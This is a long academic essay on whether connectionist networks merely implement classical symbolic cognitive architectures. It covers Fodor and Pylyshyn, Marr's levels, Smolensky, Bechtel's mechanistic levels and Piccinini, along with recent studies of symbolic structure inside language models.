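It follows that connectionism cannot provide a successful rival to the classical theory of cognitive architecture. (Fodor and Pylyshyn leave open that networks might explain some mental processes, such as drawing statistical inferences.)

Premise 3 depends on realization because it describes one system both as a network and as a classical architecture. Premise 4 depends on autonomy because it assumes that the classical theory can be complete without facts about the network. None of the premises requires the kind of composition that matters for levels of mechanism. Premise 2 involves parts and wholes, but these are symbols, which are all at the same level by Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion.

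### Does systematic thought need constituents?

Martínez-Manrique's *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism* splits the second premise into the empirical claim that systematicity is pervasive in cognition and the claim that only a compositional system of representations could plausibly explain it. To support the empirical claim, Fodor and Pylyshyn appeal to animals as well as to speakers of a language. They doubt that many animals can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but can't learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

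The claim about explanation is harder to defend. A connectionist could build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this merely stipulates systematicity, and that a theory has to identify the mechanism that ensures nature produces only systematic minds. Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, argues that the challenge of explaining systematicity is difficult mainly because its supporters accept only the kind of explanation that classical models alone can provide. If systematicity is a strong tendency with some exceptions, a training process that reliably produced both nodes would seem to explain it well enough.

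### Can a network have structure without being classical?

The third premise is that processes matter as well as representations. A network might have structured representations but only associate one with another, so that their structure didn't affect what it did next. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare such a network to David Hume's picture of the mind and doubt that it could explain why people's thoughts follow sensibly from one another.

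In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, Chalmers objects that their original argument proves too much. They begin with single nodes for A&B and A, then extend their conclusion to nodes spread over many units. If that conclusion covered every network, it would cover even one built to run a classical program, which everyone agrees has structured representations. The third premise avoids this problem by making the conclusion depend on whether a given network has structure, but Fodor and Pylyshyn then need a reason to think that networks with no classical design lack it. They observe that a spread-out node can lack constituents, and Chalmers points out that they needed to show that it must.

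Chalmers also describes an experiment with networks that seem to fit neither half of the premise. One network encoded sentences such as "John loves Michael" as patterns of activation and could decode them back into words. Another learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John", without recovering the words first. This process responds to the structure of the sentence, but the patterns don't seem to be classical if a classical representation has to contain its constituents literally, as "A&B" contains "A". The sentences were all of similar form, so the experiment is better evidence that such processing is possible than that it could support systematic thought in general. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a 1998 dissertation, likewise concludes that some connectionist models cannot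 be implementations of classical ones, unless "implementation" has an implausible meaning.

Even a network that has constituents may not implement any theory already proposed. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes whether a network implements a language of thought (a system of structured mental representations) from whether it implements a particular version, such as a given set of if-then rules. For instance, a network might represent numbers as rows of digits but add every column at once and handle the carries afterwards. Such a network could realize a classical architecture and still be evidence against the six rules as an account of how a child adds.

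Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, asks why a separate system of symbols is necessary. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network whose states have no constituents can realize a classical system whose states do. Corbí suggests that such a network might realize structured thoughts directly, without classical symbols in between. If so, classical symbols are not the only available explanation of systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network already contains classical symbols, by their definition, if the structure of a thought corresponds to physical relations that drive the network's behaviour. That reply is less convincing for patterns like those in Chalmers's experiment, where the words do not seem to be present as separate states.

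### What autonomy has to mean

Even if a network realizes a classical architecture, facts about the network could still belong in a theory of the mind, unless the fourth premise is true. Fodor and Pylyshyn support that premise by comparing psychology with geology. Scientists who model molecules don't claim to have a new theory of geology that makes talk of rocks and rivers unnecessary. Geology has its own principles, which geologists can state without mentioning molecules.

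But a theory with such principles may still need facts from a lower level to be complete. A geologist can say that rivers generally wear away soft rock faster than hard rock, but needs chemistry to explain why rainwater dissolves limestone. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) draws a related distinction between specifying a cognitive process without saying how it is implemented and claiming that the implementation cannot affect it.

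Fodor and Pylyshyn call the relationship between levels an empirical matter. They allow that anatomy may closely match function in the earliest stages of vision and the last stages of controlling movement, but they see no reason to expect this in reasoning. Their response to an argument about speed is also more cautious than the fourth premise. The argument is that a neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, so a task people do in under a second leaves time for only about 100 sequential steps, whereas a conventional program might need thousands or millions. They reply that the speed of neurons has no bearing on how fast a procedure will run unless there is at least a partial theory of how neurons carry out its basic operations. With such a theory, the speed of neurons could count against a proposed procedure.

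The fourth premise is more plausible if it excludes facts about the implementation only from the content of a classical theory, and still allows them as evidence for or against it. This weaker premise is enough to show that a network that realizes the six rules for addition is not a rival to them. It gives much less support to Fodor and Pylyshyn's suggestion that connectionism, as a theory of implementation, may constrain psychology no more than quantum mechanics does. Their reason is that "'implements' is transitive, and it goes all the way down". Neurons and quantum processes do both implement thought, but it doesn't follow that facts about each are equally informative. Quantum mechanics applies equally to a calculator that adds columns one at a time and to one that adds them all at once, whereas a wiring diagram could show which is which.

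The first premise limits the theory to states that represent something, but this does not exclude all facts about implementation, because one set of representations can implement another. A calculator that works in decimal may store each digit as four bits, with 6 as 0110. The bits stand for numbers too, so both the digits and the bits count as cognitive on Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion, although an engineer would say that the bits implement the digits. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for such hierarchies of representational levels. A network whose units represent something could therefore implement a classical system and still be part of what a theory of cognitive architecture has to describe.

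## The implementation claim judged by Marr's levels

Three years before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, the psychologist Donald Broadbent made a version of the implementation claim in Marr's terms. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a network model in which storing a memory changes many connections slightly, and each connection helps to store many memories. In *A question of levels* (1985), Broadbent granted that the brain probably stores memories in this distributed way, but held that this was a fact about Marr's implementational level. He argued that psychology is properly concerned with the computational level, and that psychological experiments are therefore irrelevant to whether memory is distributed.

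### The level Broadbent left out

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, pointed out that Marr described three levels and that Broadbent had used only two. Their model specifies how a system represents, stores and retrieves what it remembers, which places the model at the algorithmic level. They thought most psychological theories belong there too. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems people find hard and how noise affects performance, and none of this matters at the computational level.

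One such theory was John Morton's logogen model, which gives each word a detector, or logogen, that collects evidence that the word is present. The model had trouble explaining why people recognize a word more easily if they have encountered it recently. The benefit depends on whether the word returns in the same form, so the model seemed to need separate logogens for different forms of one word. The network needs no such additions, because anything that changes the pattern of activity a word produces also changes the benefit. Broadbent replied that the earlier encounter might affect the whole pathway leading to a logogen. That may allow the logogen model to fit the data, but two theories can fit the same data without one being an implementation of the other.

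Broadbent also argued that the two kinds of model are equivalent, since a distributed network can't compute anything that a system with separate storage locations can't. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that this equivalence holds only at the computational level. For example, two procedures can both put a list of 1,000 names in order, but comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists takes about 10,000, so their running times differ measurably.

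This answers Broadbent's use of Marr, but it doesn't place every network at the algorithmic level, since someone could offer a network purely as a model of how nerve cells are wired.

### Programs and physics

Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that Broadbent was partly right, because their network model seems in some sense to be at a lower level than the logogen model. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the network to the same program in assembly code. By this comparison, the network is accurate but needlessly detailed.

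They thought the comparison was misleading. A Pascal program corresponds exactly to its assembly code because a compiler generated the code from the program, but most possible assembly programs could not have come from Pascal. Nobody compiled the brain from a higher-level program, so there's no reason to assume that an exact higher-level description of it exists.

They preferred a comparison with physics that Paul Smolensky had suggested. Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory make the same predictions over much of their range, and the Newtonian ones are often far easier to work out. But Newtonian mechanics sometimes fails, and physicists use the lower-level theory to understand when. Logogens might likewise be a useful approximation to what a network does. A logogen theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three, while a network can contain the functional equivalent of half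 a logogen.

The comparison shows only that symbolic theories might be approximations. It also takes the dispute beyond Marr's three levels, because both models describe representations and procedures and so belong to the algorithmic level. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that this level may have many sublevels. Marr's scheme allows both a coarse and a fine algorithmic description of one system, but it doesn't determine whether the coarse one is exact.

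### Smolensky's conceptual and subconceptual levels

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) made exactness the central issue. A description at the conceptual level uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, such as the words "go" and "went", while one at the subconceptual level uses much finer features. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, "go" is a pattern over many units, which stand for features such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one. Each unit belongs to the patterns for many words.

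The subconceptual level isn't the level of nerve cells. Nerve cells have positions in space and exchange several kinds of signal, whereas the units of a typical model have no location and only one kind. Smolensky therefore places the subconceptual level between the neural and the conceptual. In Marr's terms, both of Smolensky's levels are algorithmic. (Smolensky also calls the finer features constituents of symbols, which sounds more like a relation between parts and wholes than like anything in Marr.)

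Smolensky's main hypothesis is that intuition, meaning skilled thinking in which people don't consciously follow rules, has a complete, formal and precise description only at the subconceptual level. A symbolic program can describe conscious rule-following quite closely. The six ACT-R rules might therefore fit a child working through 48 + 49 column by column, but not an adult who sees at once that the answer is a little under 100.

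Smolensky rejects the view that good networks are "merely implementations" of symbolic programs. That view assumes that the programs describe behaviour at the conceptual level exactly and completely. If they did, nobody would need a lower level to predict what people do, just as nobody needs to know about transistors to predict what a working calculator will display. If the programs are only approximate, accurate predictions have to come from the network.

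An ordinary computer can simulate any of these networks, but the simulation isn't a symbolic theory of the kind Smolensky opposes, because its symbols stand for activations and weights, not for words or numbers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that whether the mind uses subconceptual features has no bearing on whether its architecture is classical. They have a point, since a linguist can write an ordinary symbolic rule about features of sounds. For example, English speakers pronounce the ending "-ed" as "t" after most voiceless consonants, such as the "k" in "walk". Smolensky's case therefore rests on the claim that symbolic descriptions are inexact. In 1988 he called this a hunch that would take at least a decade to assess.

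### Replace or implement

Critics of the comparison with physics posed a dilemma. Suppose a network correctly explains how people add. Either its activity matches the steps of the six rules and it implements them, or the rules are wrong and the network replaces them. Smolensky wanted a position in between, where the rules are roughly right because of how the network works. But the critics argued that activity spread over thousands of units would be very unlikely to match, even roughly, a program designed to manipulate meaningful symbols, unless somebody had built the network to run that program.

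In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich welcomed Smolensky's project but thought its consequences could be more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. Stich argued that if connectionist networks could explain both intuition and conscious thought, we should conclude that our everyday theory of mind is false and that the states it describes don't exist.

A theory can be wrong in detail and still describe something real, so its being false doesn't mean that the things it describes don't exist. Physicists no longer think Newton's laws are exactly true, but they still think planets exist.

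The argument about miracles leaves out training. Training on millions of correct sums pushes a network toward the answers that the rules of arithmetic give, and the network can produce those answers by developing something like the rules, without anyone designing it to. But it can also get the right answers in other ways, so finding out whether networks develop such rules requires studying trained networks.

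### Three networks that add

Imagine three trained networks that add two-digit numbers. One implements the six rules because it has a distinct state for every digit and carry, and passes through these states in exactly the order the rules prescribe.

Another network always gives the right sums, but it adds both columns at once and deals with the carry afterwards. As a model of how children add, it competes with the six rules in the same way Rumelhart and McClelland said their model competed with Morton's.

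A third network usually follows the rules, but sometimes its state is halfway between "carry 1" and "carry 0", and then it is slow or makes mistakes. The rules describe it approximately. Whether it counts as an implementation depends on how much inaccuracy we are willing to ignore. McClamrock points out that we call a device an adder if it fails only for enormous numbers, but probably wouldn't if it failed for anything above 7. There may be no general rule for how much inaccuracy to allow.

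On Marr's levels, a particular network can implement a particular algorithm, but researchers have to find out whether it does. The levels therefore don't show that networks in general are implementations.

### Does "mere" follow?

A network that implements a symbolic algorithm may still matter to psychology. Marr thought that hardware affects which algorithms are practical, and Rumelhart and McClelland applied this to memory. An algorithm is a poor candidate if it has to store more events separately than the brain has synapses, or if it needs more than about one serial step per millisecond.

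Chater and Oaksford accept that networks belong to the implementation, but deny that this makes them irrelevant. They begin with the supposed limit of about 100 successive steps per second. One way to add two numbers is to move 1 at a time from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. For 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 this takes a million rounds, yet most people can do the sum in under a second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that the firing of neurons may not be the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford reply that even a limit of 10,000 steps would rule out this algorithm.

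The same sum is a problem for the six ACT-R rules, which have to fire 17 times because it has seven columns. At Anderson's estimate of about 100 milliseconds per firing, that takes 1.7 seconds, not counting the time to read the digits. People presumably treat "million" as a unit and add 1 and 1. An estimate of how long each step takes can therefore help even someone who is sure that the mind is classical choose between two symbolic algorithms.

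Their next argument is about damage. Networks often represent similar things by similar patterns, so damage to the pattern for "peach" may leave something closer to "apricot", and the system produces a related word instead of failing completely. Fodor and Pylyshyn had suggested that a classical machine could also resist damage if the contents of each memory register were spread over many places. Chater and Oaksford answer that this only protects the information, as keeping several copies would, and doesn't explain why the mistakes that do occur tend to be close in meaning to the right word.

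Chater and Oaksford also discuss everyday inferences with endless exceptions. If Fred walks past the window at nine each morning, he is going to buy a newspaper, unless it's Christmas Day, he is being mugged, or he is already reading one. A classical system seems to need all these exceptions in its rules. In a network that Geoffrey Hinton described, learning that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises the expectation that gorillas do, without anyone writing a rule about gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns. They call this a toy example, and it doesn't explain how anybody knows that Christmas affects whether Fred buys a newspaper.

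Chater and Oaksford concede too much by Marr's standards when they call all this implementation. Whether "peach" and "apricot" have similar codes is a fact about representation, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. The time a neuron takes to fire is a better example of a fact about implementation that bears on psychology.

A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer Chalmers's counterexample, a network built to run a classical program, by keeping the cognitive and implementational levels apart. On this reply, the network has structured representations at the cognitive level, under its classical description. Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing networks offered as cognitive theories in their own right, so their argument survives. But keeping the levels apart doesn't show that facts about the lower level are irrelevant to the higher one. Chater and Oaksford are right about this, even if they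 haven't shown that a classical theory of the mind is impossible.

### Symbols as a description of the task

Language models have revived the debate, because they do many things that people once took as signs of symbolic thought. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose to settle it with Marr's levels. They place symbolic systems such as logic and grammar at the computational level, as descriptions of the problems that minds have to solve. They place neural networks at the algorithmic level, as accounts of how minds and brains approximate the solutions. Broadbent had also put psychology at the computational level, but he put networks at the implementation level.

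Their evidence comes from three abilities. One is combining familiar ideas in new ways, as when a language model writes a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Another is producing new structures. About 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

The third is learning quickly from a few examples, which requires a learner to favour some guesses over others. Told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one learner might expect "3,4 -> 5" because the numbers continue in order, while another might expect "3,4 -> 3" because it looks more like the original. Researchers can give a network useful preferences through meta-learning, which trains it on many small learning problems before it faces a new one. Networks trained this way have learned artificial languages from a few examples.

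Griffiths and colleagues don't claim the match with people is complete. Language models need trillions of words of training, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Changes in capitalization or spelling can also alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. In some experiments, networks trained by meta-learning predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, better than purely symbolic models did.

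If networks without built-in symbols can do these things, we can no longer conclude that people have symbols in their heads just because people can do them. But the argument doesn't show that people lack symbols, or even that the networks do, since training might have produced them. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, and say that defenders of symbols at the algorithmic level now need new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems.

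Using symbols in a computational-level description is compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's position but does not support it. They claimed that thinking itself operates on structured symbols, which is a claim about algorithms. Marr's computational-level description of a cash register is about numbers, and it leaves open whether the register uses numerals. Similarly, a grammar can specify which sentences are correct even if nobody represents the grammar mentally.

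*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that symbols are mainly tools for communication. People also use them to describe and justify their own thinking to themselves, but on this view the thinking itself is subsymbolic.

### Symbols inside trained networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for symbols inside neural networks. A network represents its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and it isn't obvious how a vector can record the difference between 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. If the network only added a code for 4 to a code for 7, both orders would give the same vector.

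One solution, which Smolensky introduced in 1987, is to multiply each item's code by a code for its position and then add the products. Suppose the items have the codes 4 and 7, and the first and second positions have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then 4 − 7 becomes 4 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (4, 7), while 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4). Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and stretching or rotating the arrangement can hide the pattern from a human reader without destroying it.

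McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this form to the vectors inside a range of networks, including seven language models. They then replaced a network's own vectors with the ones from the equation and checked whether it behaved the same way. They tested GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. The replacements lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

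They also edited single items. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. They then subtracted the part of the representation that stood for 3 and added the part for 8, which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8 percent of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 percent.

These results are evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, where Griffiths and colleagues had found the old evidence inadequate. McCoy and colleagues still reject the view that the networks simply implement symbol systems, but they also reject the view that the success of networks lets us do without symbols. They defend what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice.

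A network could have a separate code for every combination, such as "3 in the second position", instead of combining a code for 3 with a code for the position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the equation and then tested it on them. For GPT-OSS, the equation did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic, so the model may still use separate codes for arithmetic. The study also covers only half of Marr's algorithmic level, because it examines how networks represent things but not how they produce or use those representations.

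The argument for approximation is suggestive but not decisive, because some edits may have failed due to a poor choice of positions in the equation rather than the network itself. Stronger evidence comes from a separate network that McCoy and colleagues trained to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. It got 71 percent of complex sentences right with vectors from the middle of GPT-OSS, and 96 percent with the tidier vectors from the equation, although it had trained only on the real ones. The real vectors seem to contain the symbolic pattern along with something else.

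An inexact vector can still represent an exact symbol. The voltages in an adding circuit also vary slightly, but the variations don't change which digits they represent. If a network's departures from the symbolic pattern likewise had no effect on what it computes, it would implement a symbol system as fully as the circuit does. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some of the departures are useful, perhaps because they let a model combine strict structure with the looser statistical patterns of language. In that case, a purely symbolic algorithm would leave out part of how the model works.

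## The implementation claim judged by levels of mechanism

In 1994 Bechtel found that the participants in the debate about networks had changed what they meant by a level. They began with Marr's levels of analysis, which all describe the same whole system. But when Rumelhart and McClelland compared memory models to Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory, or Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about rivers and protons, they had switched to levels of structure, where large things are made of small ones. Bechtel thought cognitive science needed levels of structure but should take them from the way biologists explain mechanisms.

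One alternative was theory reduction, in which a higher-level theory follows logically from a lower-level one, given definitions that link their terms. The standard example derives the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature from the statistics of its molecules. But a theory can't follow from one that contradicts it. Suppose a network theory predicts that a child will sometimes lose the carry in 36 + 27 and answer 53, while the six rules predict 63 every time. The rules then can't follow from the network theory, though something close to them might. In that case the network theory corrects the rules, as a later theory corrects an earlier one about the same subject, which makes the two theories rivals rather than theories at different levels.

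Mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does in terms of its organized parts, so the descriptions at two levels concern different things and can differ completely without contradicting each other. It doesn't require deducing one theory from another.

### Borrowed models

Bechtel next argued that symbolic models come from what people do in public with symbols, such as speaking sentences and writing numerals. The six rules describe what a student does with a pencil, and a symbolic theorist supposes that something inside the student does the same sort of thing. Network models were instead inspired by nerve cells, which is why their units add up weighted inputs and respond at a threshold.

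A theory of cognition has to describe the operations at the levels between the person and the cells. Many cells perform these operations together, and the operations make up a person's adding. Bechtel concluded that neither kind of model was likely to describe them well, because one borrows from too high a level and the other from too low a level.

A model's origin doesn't show that it is wrong. Physiologists took the idea of a pump from machines, and the heart is a pump. A part can also do the same kind of thing as its whole, as in the Game of Life, where giant cells can follow the same rule as the small cells inside them. But Bechtel's point shifts the burden of proof. People write numerals on paper, but that is no evidence that they have numerals in their heads. Nor is the fact that neurons excite and inhibit one another evidence that thoughts should be described that way.

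### What biochemists had to learn

Bechtel supported this with the history of biochemistry. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and in modern notation the overall reaction is:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

This accounts for every atom of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen but leaves out everything that happens in between. Eduard Buchner, who discovered in 1897 that yeast extract could ferment sugar without living cells, made the opposite mistake of attributing the whole process to one part. *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes* recounts how he proposed that a single enzyme, zymase, was responsible, and how biochemists then spent several decades purifying the many enzymes that carry out fermentation.

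Biochemists needed terms for changes to groups of atoms to describe the actual steps of fermentation. One enzyme attaches a phosphate group to the sugar, another splits a six-carbon molecule into two three-carbon ones, and another removes hydrogen. None of these steps is itself a fermentation, and counting atoms would not reveal them. By this comparison, symbols in the head may be like zymase and network units like single atoms, and the useful vocabulary may still be missing.

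Bechtel's other case is oxidative phosphorylation, in which mitochondria use energy from food to make ATP. In fermentation, certain molecules pass energy to ATP by transferring a phosphate group, so chemists spent years looking for a similar molecule in mitochondria but never found one. In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that a difference in proton concentration across a membrane supplies the energy instead. If the membrane leaks, mitochondria can go on burning food without making much ATP. Chemists already knew about the membrane, but they could not tell from a list of reactions that enclosing a space was part of the mechanism.

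A list of a network's units and weights might leave out how the network is organized. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained several small networks to identify what an object was and where it was, while another network set how much each one contributed. The small networks came to specialize in different tasks. An explanation of that system needs to mention the specialized networks, which are neither single units nor symbols.

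Optimality theory, which Smolensky developed with the linguist Alan Prince, suggests what a vocabulary for the middle level could look like. Abrahamsen and Bechtel discuss it in *Phenomena and Mechanisms*. The theory holds that languages share a set of constraints but rank them differently. English ranks the constraint against inserting vowels above the constraint against ending a syllable with a consonant, so the sounds "apot" become "a.pot". Japanese ranks the two the other way around and produces something like "a.po.to".

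The idea came partly from networks, which can settle into the state that best satisfies many conflicting constraints. But in a typical network, two constraints with weights of 2 each can together outweigh one with a weight of 3, whereas in optimality theory the higher-ranked constraint always wins. Prince and Smolensky asked why a network would produce languages with such rigid rankings, but did not answer. Abrahamsen and Bechtel also doubt that the theory describes a mechanism directly. So the theory may provide terms for describing the patterns of language without yet identifying the parts that produce them.

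### Whether "merely" follows

If the units of a network are components in a cognitive mechanism, then by Craver's criterion their activity contributes to what the mechanism does. An explanation of how the mechanism works therefore has to include them at some point.

For example, in the five-unit network that adds two binary digits, the middle unit handles the carry. If an experimenter holds this unit off during 1 + 1, the ones unit receives 1 + 1 = 2 and comes on, the twos unit stays off, and the network answers 01 instead of 10. If the experimenter changes the problem from 1 + 0 to 1 + 1, the middle unit comes on. The unit therefore passes Craver's test in both directions, and "merely" is the wrong word for it because nobody could explain how the network carries without mentioning it.

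But Fodor and Pylyshyn also claimed that networks are not rivals to the classical theory, and this could still be true. A theory of spark plugs is essential to explaining an engine, but it doesn't compete with a theory of the engine. Similarly, a theory of units could be essential to explaining a symbol processor without competing with the theory of symbol processing. To offer a rival theory, connectionists need to say how the units are organized and show that the organized whole doesn't process symbols.

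We can't tell whether a network implements a symbol system from the fact that its parts are non-symbolic. Transistors, for example, are components of computers, which process symbols, and of simple radios, which don't.

### Components of symbols or realizers of them

The claim that units implement symbols could mean that the units compose the symbols or that they realize them. An experiment could help decide which. Suppose a network records a carry in three units, which count as "carry 1" when at least two are on. If all three are on, an experimenter can switch one off without changing the carry, but no one can change the carry from 1 to 0 without changing at least one unit. The same asymmetry holds between a statue's shape and its atoms, so it is evidence that the joint state of the three units realizes the carry.

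A single unit is only part of what realizes the carry. To show that the unit is a component, the experimenter would have to vary it separately and find that it contributes to how the network carries. When three units are active, switching off one doesn't change the answer, but this doesn't prove that the unit is idle, since it may be a backup, like a second kidney. When only two are active, switching off one loses the carry, and the network outputs 53 for 36 + 27 instead of 63.

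Timing helps distinguish both relations from ordinary causation. If the three units come on and then switch on a fourth, the fourth is a later stage of processing. But the joint state of the three units and the carry it realizes have to change at the same time.

The same unit can be a component of one thing and a realizer of another. In the five-unit adder, the middle unit's being on realizes the carry and is also a component in the adding. Whether the units are components or realizers therefore depends on what they are supposed to compose or realize.

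The distinction becomes more important when several symbols share the same units. Suppose a network represents 4 − 7 with two units, one holding the sum of the numbers (11) and the other the first number minus the second (−3). If the first number changes from 4 to 5, the values become 12 and −2. Both units have changed, so the 4 has no unit to itself. Yet an experimenter can change the 4 without changing the 7 by adding 1 to both units.

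McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they replaced single items in a language model's representations. Symbols like these can affect what a system does without being components in Craver's sense, because they aren't separate, smaller parts of the network. A hierarchy based only on wholes and parts would include the network and its units but leave out the symbols, so we need the concept of realization to describe how the symbols relate to the units.

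### Rules as descriptions and rules as mechanisms

Abrahamsen and Bechtel later suggested, less combatively, that symbols and rules might describe what people do while a network explains how they do it. A mechanism could then perform symbolic activities even though its parts are not symbols and its operations are not rules. They also considered the possibility that both accounts describe mechanisms, with the symbolic one at a coarser level.

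They use the past tense as their example. On the symbolic account, people add "-ed" to regular verbs but retrieve irregular forms such as "gave" from memory. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman used a single network for both. Its input is an artificial verb stem of three sounds, each coded as six on-off features. The sound "d", for example, is 011100. The first digit marks it as a consonant, the second marks it as voiced, and the rest describe how and where the mouth makes it. The network's 18 input units pass activation through a middle layer to the output, and it uses the same connections for every verb.

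The competing accounts also have to explain how children learn the past tense. A child may say "went" at age two, "goed" at three and "went" again by four or five. Supporters of the symbolic account attribute mistakes like "goed" to a newly learned rule that displaces retrieval from memory. In a network, the patterns for different past tenses compete within a single mechanism.

If the "-ed" rule only describes which words people produce, a network that produces those words doesn't implement the rule as an inner process, any more than a planet implements the equation for its orbit. If the rule describes a coarser mechanism, researchers should be able to find organized groups of units that perform its operations. Disabling the group that retrieves "gave" should then produce "gived" and leave "needed" unaffected. In a network where every verb depends on much the same units, damage would be more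 likely to disturb both past tenses.

Some symbolic models were never meant to identify real parts. As *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* explains, someone could write a program that simulates vision by comparing and joining symbols without believing that the visual system contains anything of the kind. Such a program shows how vision might work. Claiming that the brain implements it requires evidence that its operations occur there.

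### Levels of equal standing

Piccinini goes further than Bechtel and denies that any one level is "the implementation level". Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, argue that the organized parts at each level implement the capacities of the whole above them. Neurons implement what a network does, and networks implement what a larger brain system does. If the brain contains a symbolic adder, the adder implements the person's ability to add. Being an implementation therefore can't make something irrelevant to cognition, because then the symbolic adder would be irrelevant too.

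Boone and Piccinini also hold that more than one level can be cognitive. For them, a level is cognitive to the extent that its components compute over representations in a way that helps explain a cognitive capacity. Networks of neurons can meet this condition, and perhaps single neurons can too. The flow of ions through a cell membrane doesn't, although it helps explain how neurons send signals.

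Unlike Craver, they use "realization" for the relation between organized parts and a whole, so they have no separate term for the relation between a voltage and a digit, or between a pattern of units and a carry.

In Piccinini's *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, a whole is what stays the same through certain changes in its parts, and a higher-level property is an aspect of the properties that realize it. A ship, for example, survives the replacement of a plank. Its parts do some things that the ship doesn't, such as hold one another together, but collectively they do everything the ship does. On this view, "carry 1" is what the three units' patterns 110, 101, 011 and 111 have in common, and the patterns are no more real or fundamental than the carry. This counts against both radical connectionists who dismiss symbols as a convenient fiction and classicists who dismiss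 units as mere machinery.

Piccinini concludes that psychology isn't autonomous, because we can't understand a higher level without knowing which aspect of the lower level it is. This extends the view that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and it contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn's assumption that the theory of an architecture can leave out whatever realizes that architecture. Boone and Piccinini point out that structure limits function. A neuron can't fire more than about 1,000 times a second, which limits the codes the brain can use. A mind that stores information at addresses, as a computer does, needs parts that keep their states for a long time and a way to find those parts again.

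These limits show that neuroscience could correct a classical theory, which is different from completing it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Piccinini's *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* objects that purely psychological theories often explain well on their own. It also criticizes Piccinini's sketch of vision, in which the first visual area of the cortex computes the boundaries of objects. Some edges are boundaries and others are only folds in a sheet of paper, and knowing where the brain distinguishes them doesn't explain how it does so.

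Piccinini responds to such criticism by arguing that neural computation is neither digital nor analog and that researchers have to understand it in its own terms. This resembles Bechtel's call for a new vocabulary, but it is mostly a promise. When a reader of Piccinini's *Towards a Multilevel, Mechanistic, Computational, Representational Explanation of Cognition* asked for a cognitive process that neuroscience had helped us understand better, Piccinini left specific cases to the experts. Another reader suggested face perception, because people who are experts on certain objects recognize them using some of the same brain tissue they use to recognize faces. That reader admitted that the finding wasn't conclusive.

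### When the parts stop mattering

A classicist can accept that every unit is a component and still deny that a theory of thought needs to mention units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* traces the traditional argument for this to Putnam and Fodor. Many different physical systems could have the same mental states, the argument goes, so the details of one system reveal little about the mind. Boone and Piccinini reply with the example of a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air in an engine. Manufacturers can make one out of iron, zinc or plastic, but a plastic carburettor from a lawn mower won't work in a Ford truck.

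The classicist can reasonably answer that the material matters because it affects whether the engine gets the right mixture. Once we know that the engine is getting it, the material makes no further difference to how the engine runs.

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, gives this idea a precise form. Let *A* be a higher-level fact to be explained, *B* another higher-level fact on which it depends, and *b* the lower-level detail underlying *B*. Then *A* is autonomous from *b*, given *B*, if two conditions hold:

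- P(*A* | *b*) > P(*A*), so the detail is relevant when we don't yet know *B*;
- P(*A* | *B* and *b*) = P(*A* | *B*), so the detail adds nothing once we know *B*.

Philosophers then say that *B* screens off *b*. In Robertson's example, the motion of the molecules in a kettle affects whether the water boils. But given normal conditions and a temperature of 100°C, it doesn't matter how each molecule moves.

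The three carry units illustrate both conditions. Suppose an experimenter sets each unit on or off at random while the network adds the tens digits of 36 and 27. The network writes 6 if the carry is 1 and 5 if it is 0. Four of the eight patterns count as "carry 1", so the probability of a 6 is one half. Learning that the pattern is 110 raises that probability to 1. But someone who knows that the carry is 1 already knows that the network will write 6, so also learning the pattern doesn't change the probability.

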